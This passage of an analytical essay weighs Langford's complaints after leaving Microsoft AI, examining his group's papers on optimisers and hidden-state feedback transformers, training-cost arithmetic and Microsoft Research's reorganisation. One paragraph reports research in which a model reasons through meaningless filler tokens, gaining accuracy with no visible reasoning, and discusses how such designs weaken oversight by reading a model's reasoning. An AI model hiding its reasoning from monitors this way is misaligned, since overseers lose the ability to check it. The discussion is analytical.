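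Microsoft AI could also cite its results. According to 凤凰网, Suleyman told staff on 15 October that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing. The comparison was private and used confidential information about OpenAI's models. It measured how well the base models predict information, which is only part of what makes a finished product good.

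If Microsoft AI did better than OpenAI with a quarter of the computing, as Suleyman claims, better data or methods must have made the difference. That counts against Langford's picture of a "scaling-only" organisation, but it fits his broader view that a company can gain a lot from improvements other than scale.

The case for putting most of the money into scaling is strong, but it is much harder to justify ignoring new methods, because a first test of one costs very little compared with a full training run. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models while working out how to mix its data, most of them with between 760 million and 4 billion active parameters. Langford's co-authored paper on the full-bandwidth transformer, a modified transformer, used models with one billion parameters, according to EconoTimes. Microsoft AI could presumably have spared a few runs of that size to try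 the design.

### How much of the work was on data?

Langford's remark about data is at least partly right. In June Suleyman wrote that Microsoft AI invests "heavily in data pipelines". The technical team found careful work on data quality "paramount", both for pre-training and for later performance on reasoning tests. It wrote software to extract text from different kinds of web page, removed duplicates in several stages and sorted what remained by subject and quality. The main part of the technical report has about nine pages on data and about two on the model's architecture.

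However, it also has more than twenty pages on reinforcement learning, which suggests that Microsoft AI had plenty to do besides data, although page counts are a poor measure of effort. Langford was best known for reinforcement learning, but his group was working on other things by 2026, so the mismatch may have been with the group's current projects more than with its skills.

Microsoft AI also had strict rules about data, which affected AI Frontiers beyond the New York group. It used no text generated by language models in pre-training and did not train on the output of other companies' models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) gives two main reasons. A model that imitates another is tied to its teacher's design choices, and a company can't fully understand a model's behaviour if it can't account for what shaped it.

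Microsoft Research listed "synthetic data generation pipelines" among AI Frontiers' achievements, but Microsoft AI's rules barred synthetic data from pre-training. Researchers who had built these pipelines could still have been useful in the later stages of training, where Microsoft AI did train models on their own earlier reasoning. Langford doesn't mention this conflict, but it is one of the clearest public signs that the two organisations built models differently.

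### Why were his group's ideas not used?

Langford doesn't say which ideas he proposed, who turned them down or what reasons they gave. He was also in Microsoft AI for about two months at most, which is not long to persuade a large organisation to change how it trains models.

The timing was particularly bad for proposing a new architecture. Microsoft had only recently finished pre-training MAI-Base-2 when it announced the model in mid-October, so the team had probably settled the design before AI Frontiers arrived in early September, or very soon afterwards. A lab can't easily replace a model's architecture halfway through training, so even a very good idea would probably have had to wait for the next model.

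This better explains why Microsoft AI did not use the new methods than why it did not seriously consider them. A team can read a paper and run a small experiment within weeks, although Farhadi's team was already postponing its own ideas.

The optimiser would have been a good place to start, because changing it leaves the model's architecture alone, though it still requires a lot of testing. Langford's group had developed Dion3, which he describes as an improved version of Muon, itself a newer alternative to AdamW. A refusal to try Dion3 even on small models would be good evidence for Langford's complaint, but it would look reasonable if Microsoft AI had already tried something similar and found no lasting gain. Public evidence doesn't seem to show whether Microsoft AI refused, whether it had already run such tests, or whether Langford proposed Dion3 at all.

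### The hires from the Allen Institute for AI

About six months before AI Frontiers arrived, Microsoft AI had recruited well-known researchers of its own choosing. GeekWire described the backgrounds of the four people who came from Ai2 and the University of Washington:

- *Ali Farhadi* is a computer vision specialist who had led Ai2 since July 2023. He had also co-founded Xnor.ai, a start-up that Apple bought in 2020, and run machine learning work at Apple.
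- *Hanna Hajishirzi* co-led OLMo, Ai2's family of open-source language models. She was also one of the leaders of a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science.
- *Ranjay Krishna* led the development of Molmo, a family of models that work with images as well as text.
- *Sophie Lebrecht* has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, but Suleyman praised her mainly for expanding Ai2's operations and its open-source work.

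Suleyman also praised Farhadi for releasing more than 100 models in one year at Ai2, and said that hardly anyone in natural language processing was cited more often than Hajishirzi. Someone with a general dislike of researchers would be unlikely to talk this way.

The reasons for the move also count against Langford's description. Bill Hilf, who chaired Ai2's board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the extreme frontier of AI, where companies spend billions on training. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, Ai2's main funder preferred applied projects to costly work on frontier models, which helps explain why researchers who build models were leaving. Farhadi appears to have seen Microsoft AI as a place to do more research on models, whereas Langford left because he could not do his own research there.

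Both of them could have been right, because they wanted to do different kinds of research. The Ai2 group was known for building complete models and training them efficiently. Hajishirzi, for example, co-wrote Olmix, a paper on how to mix training data, which Microsoft AI cites in the technical report as a reason to limit how often a model sees the same text. A finding like this can improve an existing pipeline almost immediately, but a new kind of transformer would replace a central part of it, and the team would have to retune much of its software.

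So if Langford meant "not research" literally, the hires show he was wrong. They fit much better with a preference for research that improves the current recipe over research that might replace it. They don't prove this, since a team can hire people known for one kind of work and still be open to another.

### Did Microsoft AI want the lab?

Suleyman's treatment of the four recruits also makes it easier to understand why Langford felt unwanted. Suleyman had hired them and publicly praised them by name. AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people, came to him through a reorganisation, and he does not seem to have publicly welcomed it. In June he had described Microsoft AI as "a lean, fast-moving lab" that worked in small teams with short-term goals. It is not obvious where a whole lab with its own director, projects and habits would fit into that.

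Still, busy managers who have no plan for new arrivals can easily seem not to want them. It would help to know who asked for the transfer. If Suleyman or Farhadi did, they presumably wanted at least some of the lab, perhaps the people working on agents. If more senior executives imposed it on them, Langford's impression is more believable.

Microsoft AI does not seem to have replied to Langford publicly, although Suleyman was willing to discuss model training at the time. 新浪网's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reported that on 22 November he told OpenAI's chief scientist that Microsoft fully supported an OpenAI initiative for more transparency and would share its own progress in pre-training.

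None of the other founding leaders seems to have explained their position publicly either. They may have shared Langford's objection to scaling, been more bothered by the forced transfer, or had better offers. An account from someone who led the agent work would be especially useful because that work was much closer to Microsoft AI's plans. If that person also found it impossible to get new ideas considered, the problem was probably broader than a poor match between Microsoft AI and one group in New York.

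## Was the research worth what Langford says it was?

Langford's complaint about Microsoft AI's leaders depends partly on his claim that "returns to research are real and significant", which outsiders can check. His post supports this with three papers from his New York group and a set of experiments by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The papers show real gains, mostly on small models. He also suggests that such research could halve the cost of training and running models, but that is much less certain and depends more on ByteDance's result than on his own group's.

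### A new training objective

A language model normally learns by predicting the next token in text. At each position it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that sums up its processing so far, and uses it to make the prediction. Ordinary training corrects only the prediction, so the hidden state can be a disorganized record of the text, as long as it contains enough information to predict the next token.

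In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025) gave the model a second task. An extra network, trained alongside the transformer, predicts the hidden state at the next position from the current hidden state and the next token. The predicted state must also be good enough to predict tokens from.

Someone following a chess game from a list of moves could do something similar by keeping the board in mind, because the current position and the next move determine the new position. A few hunches about likely moves would not be enough. The extra task pushes the model towards keeping track of something like the board.

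Teoh and colleagues report that the new objective brought significant gains in reasoning, planning and language modelling over next-token training and other methods. Langford says that it "enables extrapolation", and some of their experiments support him. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recall in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that on some difficult artificial tasks the transformer failed on sequences longer than those in its training. But the extra network could keep predicting one state after another without error at any length.

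So the extrapolation is real, but the extra network did the extrapolating, and the tasks were artificial. The result also doesn't show that models would become cheaper to train or run. It matters to Langford's cost argument mainly because his group got the idea for the Full-Bandwidth Transformer from it.

### A cheaper optimiser

Training consists of many small corrections. The model predicts some text, and the training software measures the error and calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce it. The optimiser then uses these calculations to change the parameters. AdamW, the optimiser Microsoft AI used for its June model, adjusts each parameter more or less separately.

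Muon, which comes from outside Microsoft, works on whole matrices of parameters. Any correction M to such a matrix breaks down into independent patterns of change, each with its own strength:

M = UΣVᵀ

U and V describe the patterns, and Σ holds their strengths. Muon sets all the strengths to one and applies UVᵀ. If one pattern has a strength of 100 and another a strength of 1, a plain update would move the model almost entirely along the stronger one. Muon moves it equally far along both, so the model needs fewer steps. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites earlier work in which Muon doubled the compute efficiency of AdamW.

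But each step takes longer with Muon. It approximates UVᵀ in five rounds of three matrix multiplications each, and doubling a matrix's width and height multiplies the work by eight. If the matrix is split across several chips, the chips also have to exchange their pieces first.

Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, reduced the cost in four ways:

- They rearranged the calculation so that most of it happens on a smaller, square matrix. The result is mathematically identical.
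- The square matrix is symmetric, so their chip code calculates half of it and copies the rest.
- Dion3 processes only some of the rows or columns at each step and uses later steps to make up for the error.
- The chips exchange data in a few large batches instead of many small ones.

On a model with seven billion parameters, Muon's optimiser step took 26 times as long as AdamW's, while Dion3's took four times as long. Models trained with Dion3 were as good as those trained with Muon, or better. Skipping rows is the riskiest of the four changes because it alters what the model learns. But *Dion2* (2025) tested an earlier version on a one-billion-parameter model with 100 billion tokens, and found that updating a quarter of the columns at each step gave nearly the same quality as full Muon.

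These timings cover only the optimiser's step, and most training time normally goes on the model's calculations. If Muon's step took a tenth of the training time, making it six times faster would cut the total by about 8%.

Langford's description of Dion3 is fair, but most of the benefit over AdamW comes from Muon itself. Microsoft AI might have gained more from adopting any version of Muon than from choosing Dion3 over the other versions, though Dion3 would have kept the computational overhead down.

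### Feeding the hidden state back

The Full-Bandwidth Transformer is the group's paper that bears most directly on cost. A standard transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, uses the final hidden state to choose the next token, and then starts again at the bottom layer with only that token. In Wang and colleagues' models, the hidden state was a list of 1,536 numbers, whereas one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information.

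Attention still gives later tokens access to earlier processing, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced. The top layer's result never returns to the bottom for further processing, so a model doing a long sum has to write its running total as text or compute it again.

The Full-Bandwidth Transformer feeds the whole hidden state back together with the token:

input = (W₁ × h) ⊙ σ(W₂ × e)

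Here h is the previous hidden state and e is the list of numbers that represents the new token. The model learns the matrices W₁ and W₂. The function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number, so the token acts like a row of volume controls on the hidden state. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token. In a speed test on one chip, the model generated 209 tokens a second instead of 214.

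Feedback makes training harder. An ordinary transformer trains quickly because it processes every position in a text at once, but with feedback each position depends on the result from the one before. Wang and colleagues approximated the feedback with repeated passes. The model processes the whole text normally, shifts all its hidden states one place to the right, combines them with the tokens and processes the text again. After three passes, further ones made almost no difference. Each extra pass takes about as much computation as the first, so in the larger runs they added them only in the last quarter of training.

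The two lead authors, Xi Wang and Ziyang Cai, did this work as interns at AI Frontiers. The team trained models with one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Its main claim is that these models matched or came close to standard models trained on roughly 50% more data.

The table gives scores after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP test programming. For the Full-Bandwidth (FB) models, the table shows the best result from three ways of running them. At 400 billion tokens there were two versions, one with more extra passes than the other. The last row counts the extra passes as if they were additional tokens.

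| | Standard, 200B tokens | FB, 200B | Standard, 400B | FB, 400B, fewer passes | FB, 400B, more passes | Standard, 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 62.9 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 71.8 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (%) | 37.2 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (%) | 38.6 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Training cost (billions of tokens) | 200 | 256 | 400 | 512 | 600 | 1,000 |

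The models did rather better on these tests than the main claim suggests. With 200 billion training tokens, the Full-Bandwidth model performed about as well as a standard model trained on twice as many. With 400 billion tokens and more passes, it beat the trillion-token model on three of the four tests.

But the trillion-token model may have been a weak baseline. It trained in batches four times as large, so it made only about 830,000 updates, compared with 1.3 million for the 400-billion-token models. The Full-Bandwidth models also had three passes throughout instruction tuning, while the standard models had one. Wang and colleagues found little difference on separate tests of writing and following instructions. So "roughly 50% more" is a sensible summary of the evidence.

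### ByteDance's larger claim

Langford's remark about a model of twice the size refers to *Recycler*, which ByteDance Seed published on 25 October 2026, less than two weeks before his post. Like the Full-Bandwidth Transformer, Recycler feeds the previous hidden state into the next step, but it uses a small adapter instead of the volume controls. The two are similar enough that Langford's word "variant" is fair.

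ByteDance's researchers started from multi-token prediction, a technique in which a small add-on to a model guesses several tokens ahead. An add-on with about 2% of the main model's parameters predicted text about as well as a separate model a quarter of the main model's size. The add-on did so because it received the main model's hidden state, which the researchers concluded was worth passing on in general.

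ByteDance's researchers report that a model with Recycler outperformed models with two to three times as many parameters, even when they added Recycler late in training. Adding it earlier worked even better. This supports Langford's reading, and "twice the size" is at the low end of the range ByteDance reports.

But ByteDance found the gains particularly in reasoning and mathematics. That makes sense, because carrying intermediate results forward should help most with problems that take several steps. A larger model also has more room to store facts, and feeding back the hidden state may not make up for that, so Recycler could match a model twice its size at algebra and still answer fewer history questions correctly.

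Adding the technique to a finished model may also be hard. Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026), in *The Temporal Residual*, tried this with Recycler and got only a fifth of the improvement in prediction that their own design achieved. They could not get the Full-Bandwidth Transformer to work. Their test used only half a billion tokens, and both methods were mainly intended for pretraining, so their results don't contradict ByteDance's. But a company might have to wait for its next model to benefit from either method.

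### Would this halve costs?

A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A standard one-billion-parameter model needs about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations to train on 600 billion tokens and 2.4 × 10²¹, one third fewer, to train on 400 billion. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer would save that third if it could match the longer run with 400 billion tokens and no extra computation per token.

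The extra passes reduce this saving. The version with fewer passes uses 1.28 times as much compute per token, so it saves about 15%. The version with more uses 1.5 times as much and saves nothing.

The lower-compute version, which mixed different numbers of passes, was stable at 200 billion tokens, but at 400 billion it became unstable when Wang and colleagues ran the feedback for more steps than it had trained on. Replacing the final three-pass stage with four passes fixed this. By the same arithmetic, the model would then use about 1.31 times the standard compute per token, and the saving would be about 13%.

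The results in the table allow a more generous estimate. If a Full-Bandwidth model trained on 200 billion tokens matches a standard one trained on 400 billion, it needs 256 units of training instead of 400. That 36% reduction would be very good, but it is less than half.

None of this greatly reduces the computation needed to run the model. Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token, regardless of how long the model was trained. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer is the same size as the standard model and generates text about 2% more slowly. Its MATH-500 answers were 2% to 3% shorter, which roughly offsets the slower speed.

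ByteDance's result would reduce the computation needed for inference, because a model that matches one of twice the size needs about half as many operations for each token it generates. With the same number of training tokens, it also needs half the training computation, before counting any extra passes. If Recycler needed as many passes as the Full-Bandwidth Transformer, the training saving would fall to between 25% and 36%.

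Langford's talk of halving is therefore accurate for inference if ByteDance's result holds up, but probably too optimistic for training. Inference may well matter more. By these formulas, generating three tokens takes as much computing as training on one, so a popular model can soon use more computing for inference than it did for training. Halving the calculations would not quite halve the bill, because companies also pay for memory and idle chips.

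Langford compares the possible saving with total industry investment of nearly a trillion dollars, which makes it look enormous, but even a much smaller saving would be worth having. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, cite a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was considering capital spending of $70 billion this year. If a tenth of that went on training models, a 15% saving would be worth about $1 billion.

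The Full-Bandwidth Transformer could also be useful to a company that is short of good text, because even the version that saves no computing gets more out of each token. Microsoft AI bans synthetic data in pre-training, which limits how much training data it has, so this could have been a good reason to try the method.

### Do gains on small models last?

The main objection to Langford's argument is that one billion parameters is very small, and Microsoft AI's technical team had already warned that gains often fade with scale. Wang and colleagues accept that they have not tested larger models. They make the plausible prediction that those will benefit more, because the hidden state at the top of a deeper stack should contain richer information.

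Their own results are mixed. On the four tests in the table, the Full-Bandwidth model led a standard model with the same number of tokens by an average of 4.9 points at 200 billion tokens, but by only 2.4 at 400 billion with the same mix of passes. Much of the drop comes from HumanEval, a small test, but the lead also shrank on the other three.

The gain did not shrink when measured in tokens. Standard models also improve more slowly as training goes on, so each additional point takes more tokens. At 400 billion tokens, the version with fewer passes was about level with the trillion-token model, ahead on two tests and behind on two. That is a slightly better token ratio than at 200 billion, though the large batches may have held the trillion-token model back. The result is fairly encouraging, because a company deciding what to spend should care more about tokens saved than about points. But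 it only covers longer training, and bigger models could behave differently.

#### Evidence from larger models

The Temporal Residual gives some evidence from a model about four times as large. Cai, a lead author of the Full-Bandwidth paper, developed it with colleagues at Princeton. It gives each token a second stream of information, which the model carries forward from token to token. Every layer can read from and write to this stream. At first the stream doesn't affect the layers, so the model starts out exactly as it was before.

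Cai and colleagues added the second stream to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, and trained it on five billion more tokens. They also trained a standard copy of the model on the same data. Their version scored higher on three mathematics competitions, by 13 points on AIME 2025, 7 on AIME 2024 and 5 on AMC 2023.

Those comparisons used equal data, but the new version needed more computing. In a second comparison, the new version was fine-tuned on only half a billion tokens and was still 3.6 points ahead on competition mathematics, although the standard model had used 1.4 times as much computing. On a broader set of tests, the two were level at equal computing. The lead on competition problems also fell from 7.5 points to 4.2 after reinforcement learning, so later training can produce part of the same improvement.

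This is good evidence that the idea works beyond one billion parameters, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence that the idea lowers costs. The new model's solutions were 9% to 16% shorter, but it ran at only 66% to 86% of the standard speed, so most answers would take longer to produce.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes a related model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens. The model is a looped transformer, which repeats a block of layers several times for each token. More repetition made it much better at mathematics and programming. Loops can therefore help at that size too, but this model improves by doing more work per token, which is the opposite of the saving Langford wants.

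#### Has a leading company adopted the idea?

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which some people might cite here, was only rumored to use a looped transformer in early September 2026. The Information reported on 1 September that OpenAI might be using one, according to 第一财经's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026). On 9 September, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

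According to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, was no more than twice that of GPT-4. That limit allows a modest loop but probably rules out the kind of feedback in the Full-Bandwidth Transformer, where the chain of hidden computation gets longer with every token. Astra is therefore weak evidence for the design from Langford's group, even if the report about loops is right.

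Pachocki was worried that confused reporting would start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The approach taken by Langford's group does make monitoring harder. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is more difficult with theirs. Cai and colleagues demonstrated the problem clearly by training their model with meaningless filler tokens in place of some of the reasoning. Its accuracy on GSM8K with no visible reasoning rose from 21% to 40% when it could produce a thousand of these tokens before answering. The improvement disappeared when they erased the stream that the model carried forward. A company would have to weigh any savings against this loss of oversight.

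The optimiser work has much better evidence at large scale. Muon began in small experiments and has since worked on some of the largest models. Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and Amsel and colleagues say that GLM-5 used it too. Moonshot was partly lucky, because its software happened to divide the model among chips in a way that suited Muon, and most of the model's matrices were small. Dion3 is meant to make Muon practical without such luck. Part of its saving comes from doing exactly the same calculation faster, and there is no reason for that to stop working in a bigger model.

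ByteDance has also bet heavily on scaling. 邓 and 张 report that Zhu Wenjia, one of the leaders of its Seed AI group, wants the next model to be significantly larger. In early 2025 the group set up a separate research unit, Seed Edge, and freed it from performance reviews so that it could work on long-term ideas. One result was Ouro, a looped transformer released that October. ByteDance's leaders evidently think they can pursue both scaling and this kind of research, which supports Langford's view that a company can do so. This doesn't prove that ByteDance uses Recycler or Ouro in its main products.

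### What would a large test have to show?

The best test would compare standard and Full-Bandwidth models at several sizes, from one billion to perhaps 36 billion parameters, because a single large model would not show whether the advantage holds as models grow. Microsoft AI already tests other changes this way with its scaling ladder. The comparison would have to count the extra passes, so the new design would need to match standard models trained on at least 1.28 to 1.5 times as many tokens to save any computing.

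Microsoft AI would have to change how it measures the result, though. Its ladder compares models by their loss, or prediction error. Loss can be misleading for models with feedback, because they compute differently in training and in use. Cai and colleagues compared eight ways of training their model, and the version with the lowest loss solved problems no better than the standard model. The researchers would need to measure the loss with enough passes to imitate normal use, and also check the model's answers.

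The standard models should also have every advantage they would have in a real product, including multi-token prediction, which can speed them up by producing several tokens in one step. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer can't yet use this because it needs the finished hidden state of one token before it can start on the next. Losing that speed-up could easily outweigh the new design's savings.

Reinforcement learning would be another hurdle. When Cai and colleagues trained an earlier version of their model without replaying its exact hidden states, its accuracy fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Replaying the states prevented the collapse, but the replay is exact only if the current version of the model generated the answers. Large training systems often use answers from a slightly older version to save time. Zhang (2026) proposes a similar design with its own replay method in *Recurrent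 Looped Transformer*, and says that the benefits for reasoning, hardware efficiency and reinforcement learning "remain to be established".

To justify Langford's claim about halving inference costs, a model would have to pass all this and still match a standard model twice its size on factual knowledge and ordinary writing as well as mathematics, while serving many users at once.

Such a test would take a lot of compute at its largest scale, but little at first. The first step, repeating the largest Full-Bandwidth run with fewer passes, would take about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Microsoft AI used roughly 900 times as much on each model when it compared two data mixtures. If the gain had disappeared at four or ten billion parameters, Microsoft AI would have had a good reason to stop there.

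## What do the exits show about how Microsoft Research fared?

Before leaving the company, Langford talked to people at Microsoft Research about going back. He says he decided against it because he thought his research would have "no path to real use" from there, and because he feared that the division's "basic deal" of "do good work and good things happen" had broken down.

The worry about the deal needs much more evidence than what happened to one lab, because it is about everyone in the division, while the worry about use is mostly about his own prospects.

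### Could his research have reached users?

Langford reasons that he could not get new methods adopted while he worked inside Microsoft AI, so he would have even less chance from a separate division. This is fairly convincing for his own field, because Microsoft AI trains the company's largest models. It is therefore the main group at Microsoft that would use a new optimiser or a new kind of transformer, and researchers elsewhere have no say over its plans.

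It is less convincing for other kinds of research. According to Microsoft's *Doug Burger*, a profile of the executive who runs Microsoft Research's core labs, Burger's research teams spent 2008 to 2018 designing hardware for large computing systems. Microsoft says every server it deploys in its cloud now includes a hardware platform that Burger's team designed. A company profile will be flattering, but this is a specific claim about a very large product.

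AI Frontiers' work on agents also had some influence on products. AI Engineer's *Microsoft Research* says that AutoGen is in maintenance mode and that new projects are directed to its successor, Microsoft Agent Framework. The researchers' ideas therefore lasted beyond the project, though some of the researchers may have been disappointed that Microsoft stopped developing the original.

Microsoft AI could also adopt methods from papers Microsoft Research publishes, as it did with published work from Google and Nvidia for parts of its June model. But the researchers would have no control over whether or when this happened, and Langford evidently wanted some control.

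In *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption* (Albergotti, 2025), Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, described a more general obstacle. A researcher who disrupts the company from inside harms its existing business, Lee said, but one who holds back will "get blamed for missing it" if a competitor does it first. This doesn't fit Langford's case very well, because a cheaper way to train models would not threaten Microsoft's sales. It could, however, upset the schedule of the team that had to adopt it.

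### Why is one transfer weak evidence about the deal?

Langford's evidence that the deal has broken down is that Microsoft moved AI Frontiers even though, as far as he can tell, the group did good work. He would not be surprised if this happened again until Microsoft Research's leaders develop "a will to effectively organize to meet the moment".

One case can't establish this, because the deal is a claim about what usually happens to people who do good work. Testing it requires looking at how other productive labs fared. AI Frontiers was also unusual because its work overlapped with Microsoft AI's more than, say, research on weather or cryptography does, so Microsoft might have moved it even if it was treating every other lab well.

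Whether the transfer was bad for the lab is also debatable. An executive could have seen it as a reward because it offered a chance of more computing power, and some of the agent researchers may have agreed. But Langford objects partly because nobody asked for the lab's consent, which is a reasonable complaint. Many people join a research division to choose their own problems, and they lose much of that freedom if the company can put them under managers with a different plan.

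Microsoft Research also broke the deal much more severely in 2014, when Microsoft closed the division's whole Silicon Valley lab. In an open letter to academic researchers, Microsoft said that every organisation in the company had to take part in the job cuts, and called the decisions "extremely complicated and personally painful". The lab's researchers lost their jobs, whereas the AI Frontiers staff kept theirs. Good work therefore never guaranteed good treatment, yet twelve years later the division still had enough of its reputation for Langford to consider returning.

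Langford had worked at Microsoft for many years, so his impression is probably based on more than the one case he mentions. Better evidence would be several successful labs that Microsoft moved or closed within a short time, or researchers elsewhere in the division who left for the same reason.

### What happened to the other labs?

In March 2026, Microsoft Research listed three "research missions" (AI for Science, AI Frontiers and Health Futures) and eight regional labs. A newer list omits AI Frontiers, which moved to Microsoft AI, but also Health Futures and the Africa lab in Nairobi. Microsoft Research gives no reasons for the changes.

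Health Futures is the more important of the two for Langford's argument because it was about as large as AI Frontiers. Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Health Futures* (2022), a page last updated on 9 August 2026, still named Jonathan Carlson as managing director, had 47 people on its staff list, and did not mention a move.

Health Futures may have moved to Microsoft Science, a group set up around Lee that covers medicine and biology, or to Microsoft AI, which was building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic. Microsoft may also have only rearranged its website. If Health Futures left, Microsoft Research lost two labs of about 50 people in the same year, which would make Langford's worry much more serious. It would still matter whether the health researchers had wanted to go.

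The Nairobi lab is harder to explain as part of a plan to build better models. Microsoft Research highlighted work with smallholder farmers in Kenya in its review of 2025, and Microsoft does not seem to have announced a closure. The lab's staff could still be working there under another lab's name.

Other parts of Microsoft Research were growing. It opened a lab in Singapore in July 2025, its first in Southeast Asia, and has also opened one in Tokyo. Both belong to its Asian lab, so they don't appear separately on the main list.

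The newest lab on the list is Catalyst. The web page for Microsoft Research's *Catalyst Lab* (2026) is dated 6 March 2026, and its main picture was uploaded in January, so the division was probably planning the lab well before AI Frontiers left. Microsoft Research says Catalyst's teams are "small, highly technical, and cross-disciplinary" and build working systems while staying close to what users need. This sounds a lot like the organised research Langford wanted in 2023. It counts slightly against his claim that the division's leaders lack the will to organise, though Catalyst has little public work to judge it by so far.

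Microsoft Research kept AI for Science and seven of its eight regional labs, including the one in New York where Langford had worked. It also continued to do research on AI in general. In *What AI gets wrong and what failure teaches us*, a podcast that Hughes (2026) published for Microsoft Research on 6 October, Jennifer Neville discussed her work on "surprising failures" that make it hard for AI to handle complexity. AI Engineer also lists Aurora, a large weather forecasting model, among the division's projects.

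The only clear figure for the division's size comes from Burger's profile, which lists over 700 researchers and engineers in the core labs. AI Frontiers had roughly one-fourteenth as many people. Without a comparable figure from an earlier year, outsiders can't tell whether the core labs were growing or shrinking. Microsoft does not seem to publish the division's budget or its share of the company's computing power, which would be much better measures of its standing than a list of labs.

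Microsoft's job cuts don't show how Microsoft Research fared. The Straits Times' *Microsoft AI layoffs* (2026) reported in July that the company was cutting about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, as it restructured parts of its commercial and Xbox businesses. The cost of data centres was also putting pressure on its cash flow. The report gives no sign that Microsoft looked for savings in research, though a company in that position might well do so.

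### Peter Lee and the change of leadership

Peter Lee was the best-known person to leave Microsoft's research side in the autumn of 2026, but he had stopped running Microsoft Research about six months earlier. In March, GeekWire reported that Lee was leaving that job to become president of Microsoft Science, which covers the physical, biological and medical sciences. Igor Tsyganskiy took over Microsoft Research as executive vice president.

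Lee wrote on LinkedIn that the new role would "reduce my management responsibilities" and let him spend as much time as possible on technical work. He planned to begin with computer simulations of patients and labs for biomedical research. He had led the division for several years. GeekWire reported in March that he started in September 2022, but it had earlier reported that Microsoft named him head in 2020.

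Lee announced that he was leaving Microsoft altogether in the week of 1 October, as Stiffler reported. He had spent 16 years there. His plan was to join the Mercedes Formula 1 team in a new role as AI adviser, and he told Herrera that he had "always wanted to be a racer" and had raced karts when he was young. He expected to work on four things:

- physics problems for the team's car
- sharing data between departments that had kept it separate
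- financial and predictive models
- advice on how the sport's regulators might govern the use of AI

The contract was for one year, with an option for a second.

Lee's account of his move is easy to believe. *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream* (Bishop, 2026) presented it the same way, and GeekWire had written in 2025 about his hobby of converting classic cars to electric power. The lack of complaints proves little, because a senior executive who leaves on good terms would be unlikely to criticise the company in public. But nothing connects his exit to AI Frontiers, and someone unhappy about the state of AI research would have had more obvious places to go than a racing team.

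Herrera describes Lee's exit as part of a wave of senior departures from Microsoft. Ryan Roslansky, who oversaw LinkedIn and Office, and Frank X. Shaw, the head of communications, were also leaving, and Phil Spencer and Rajesh Jha had retired earlier in the year. These people ran very different parts of the business, so their exits suggest a lot of change at the top as Nadella reorganised the company, but they don't point to a problem specific to research.

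The handover in March matters more for AI Frontiers. Tsyganskiy had run Microsoft Research for only about six months when the lab moved, and he was still Microsoft's chief information security officer, a job he had held since 2023. The security job may have left him less time to argue over one lab of 50 people. But as an executive vice president who also ran security, he may have had more influence with Nadella than a full-time research director would have had.

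It is not public whether Tsyganskiy supported the transfer of AI Frontiers, opposed it or had no choice. When he took over, he called foundational research essential to Microsoft's success and said it was equally important to "translate these advances into real-world impact". He could have used the second point to justify moving AI Frontiers closer to products. Burger had run the core labs since 2023, so most of the division kept the same day-to-day leader.

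### Did Microsoft Research lose standing?

If Microsoft Research was losing ground to Microsoft AI, one would expect computing power, staff and important decisions to move to Microsoft AI, and the research division's leaders to be unable to prevent it. Some of this happened. In the March memo that promised computing power to Suleyman's effort, Nadella and Suleyman called progress on AI models "more critical than ever" to the company. Six months later, the staff of AI Frontiers also moved to Microsoft AI.

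This explanation accounts less well for the new labs and the survival of most of the old ones. Microsoft would have little reason to open labs in Singapore and Tokyo, or start Catalyst, if it no longer valued the division. The division does seem to have lost standing in developing general-purpose language models, but there is little evidence of a wider decline.

Alternatively, Microsoft may have moved only the work closest to its products. Agents and language models would then go to Microsoft AI, while science, hardware and theory would stay where they were. This mostly matches the list of labs, and it fits the business case for the merger, which was strongest for the agent work.

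If Microsoft planned to move only product work, the transfer of Langford's group is the hardest part to explain, because its work on new training objectives and changes to the transformer is a long way from a finished product. Microsoft may have transferred the lab as a unit without looking closely at what each group did. That would be careless, but it would not show that the company had given up on basic research. If Microsoft has also closed the Nairobi lab, that would be hard to explain too, because moving product work wouldn't require it.

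Both explanations can be right. When Microsoft decided that language models belonged in Microsoft AI, it left most of its research division alone but took away the subject that mattered most to the company. A chemistry researcher might hardly have noticed the change, but it removed most of Langford's reason to go back.

### Were rivals simply hiring hard?

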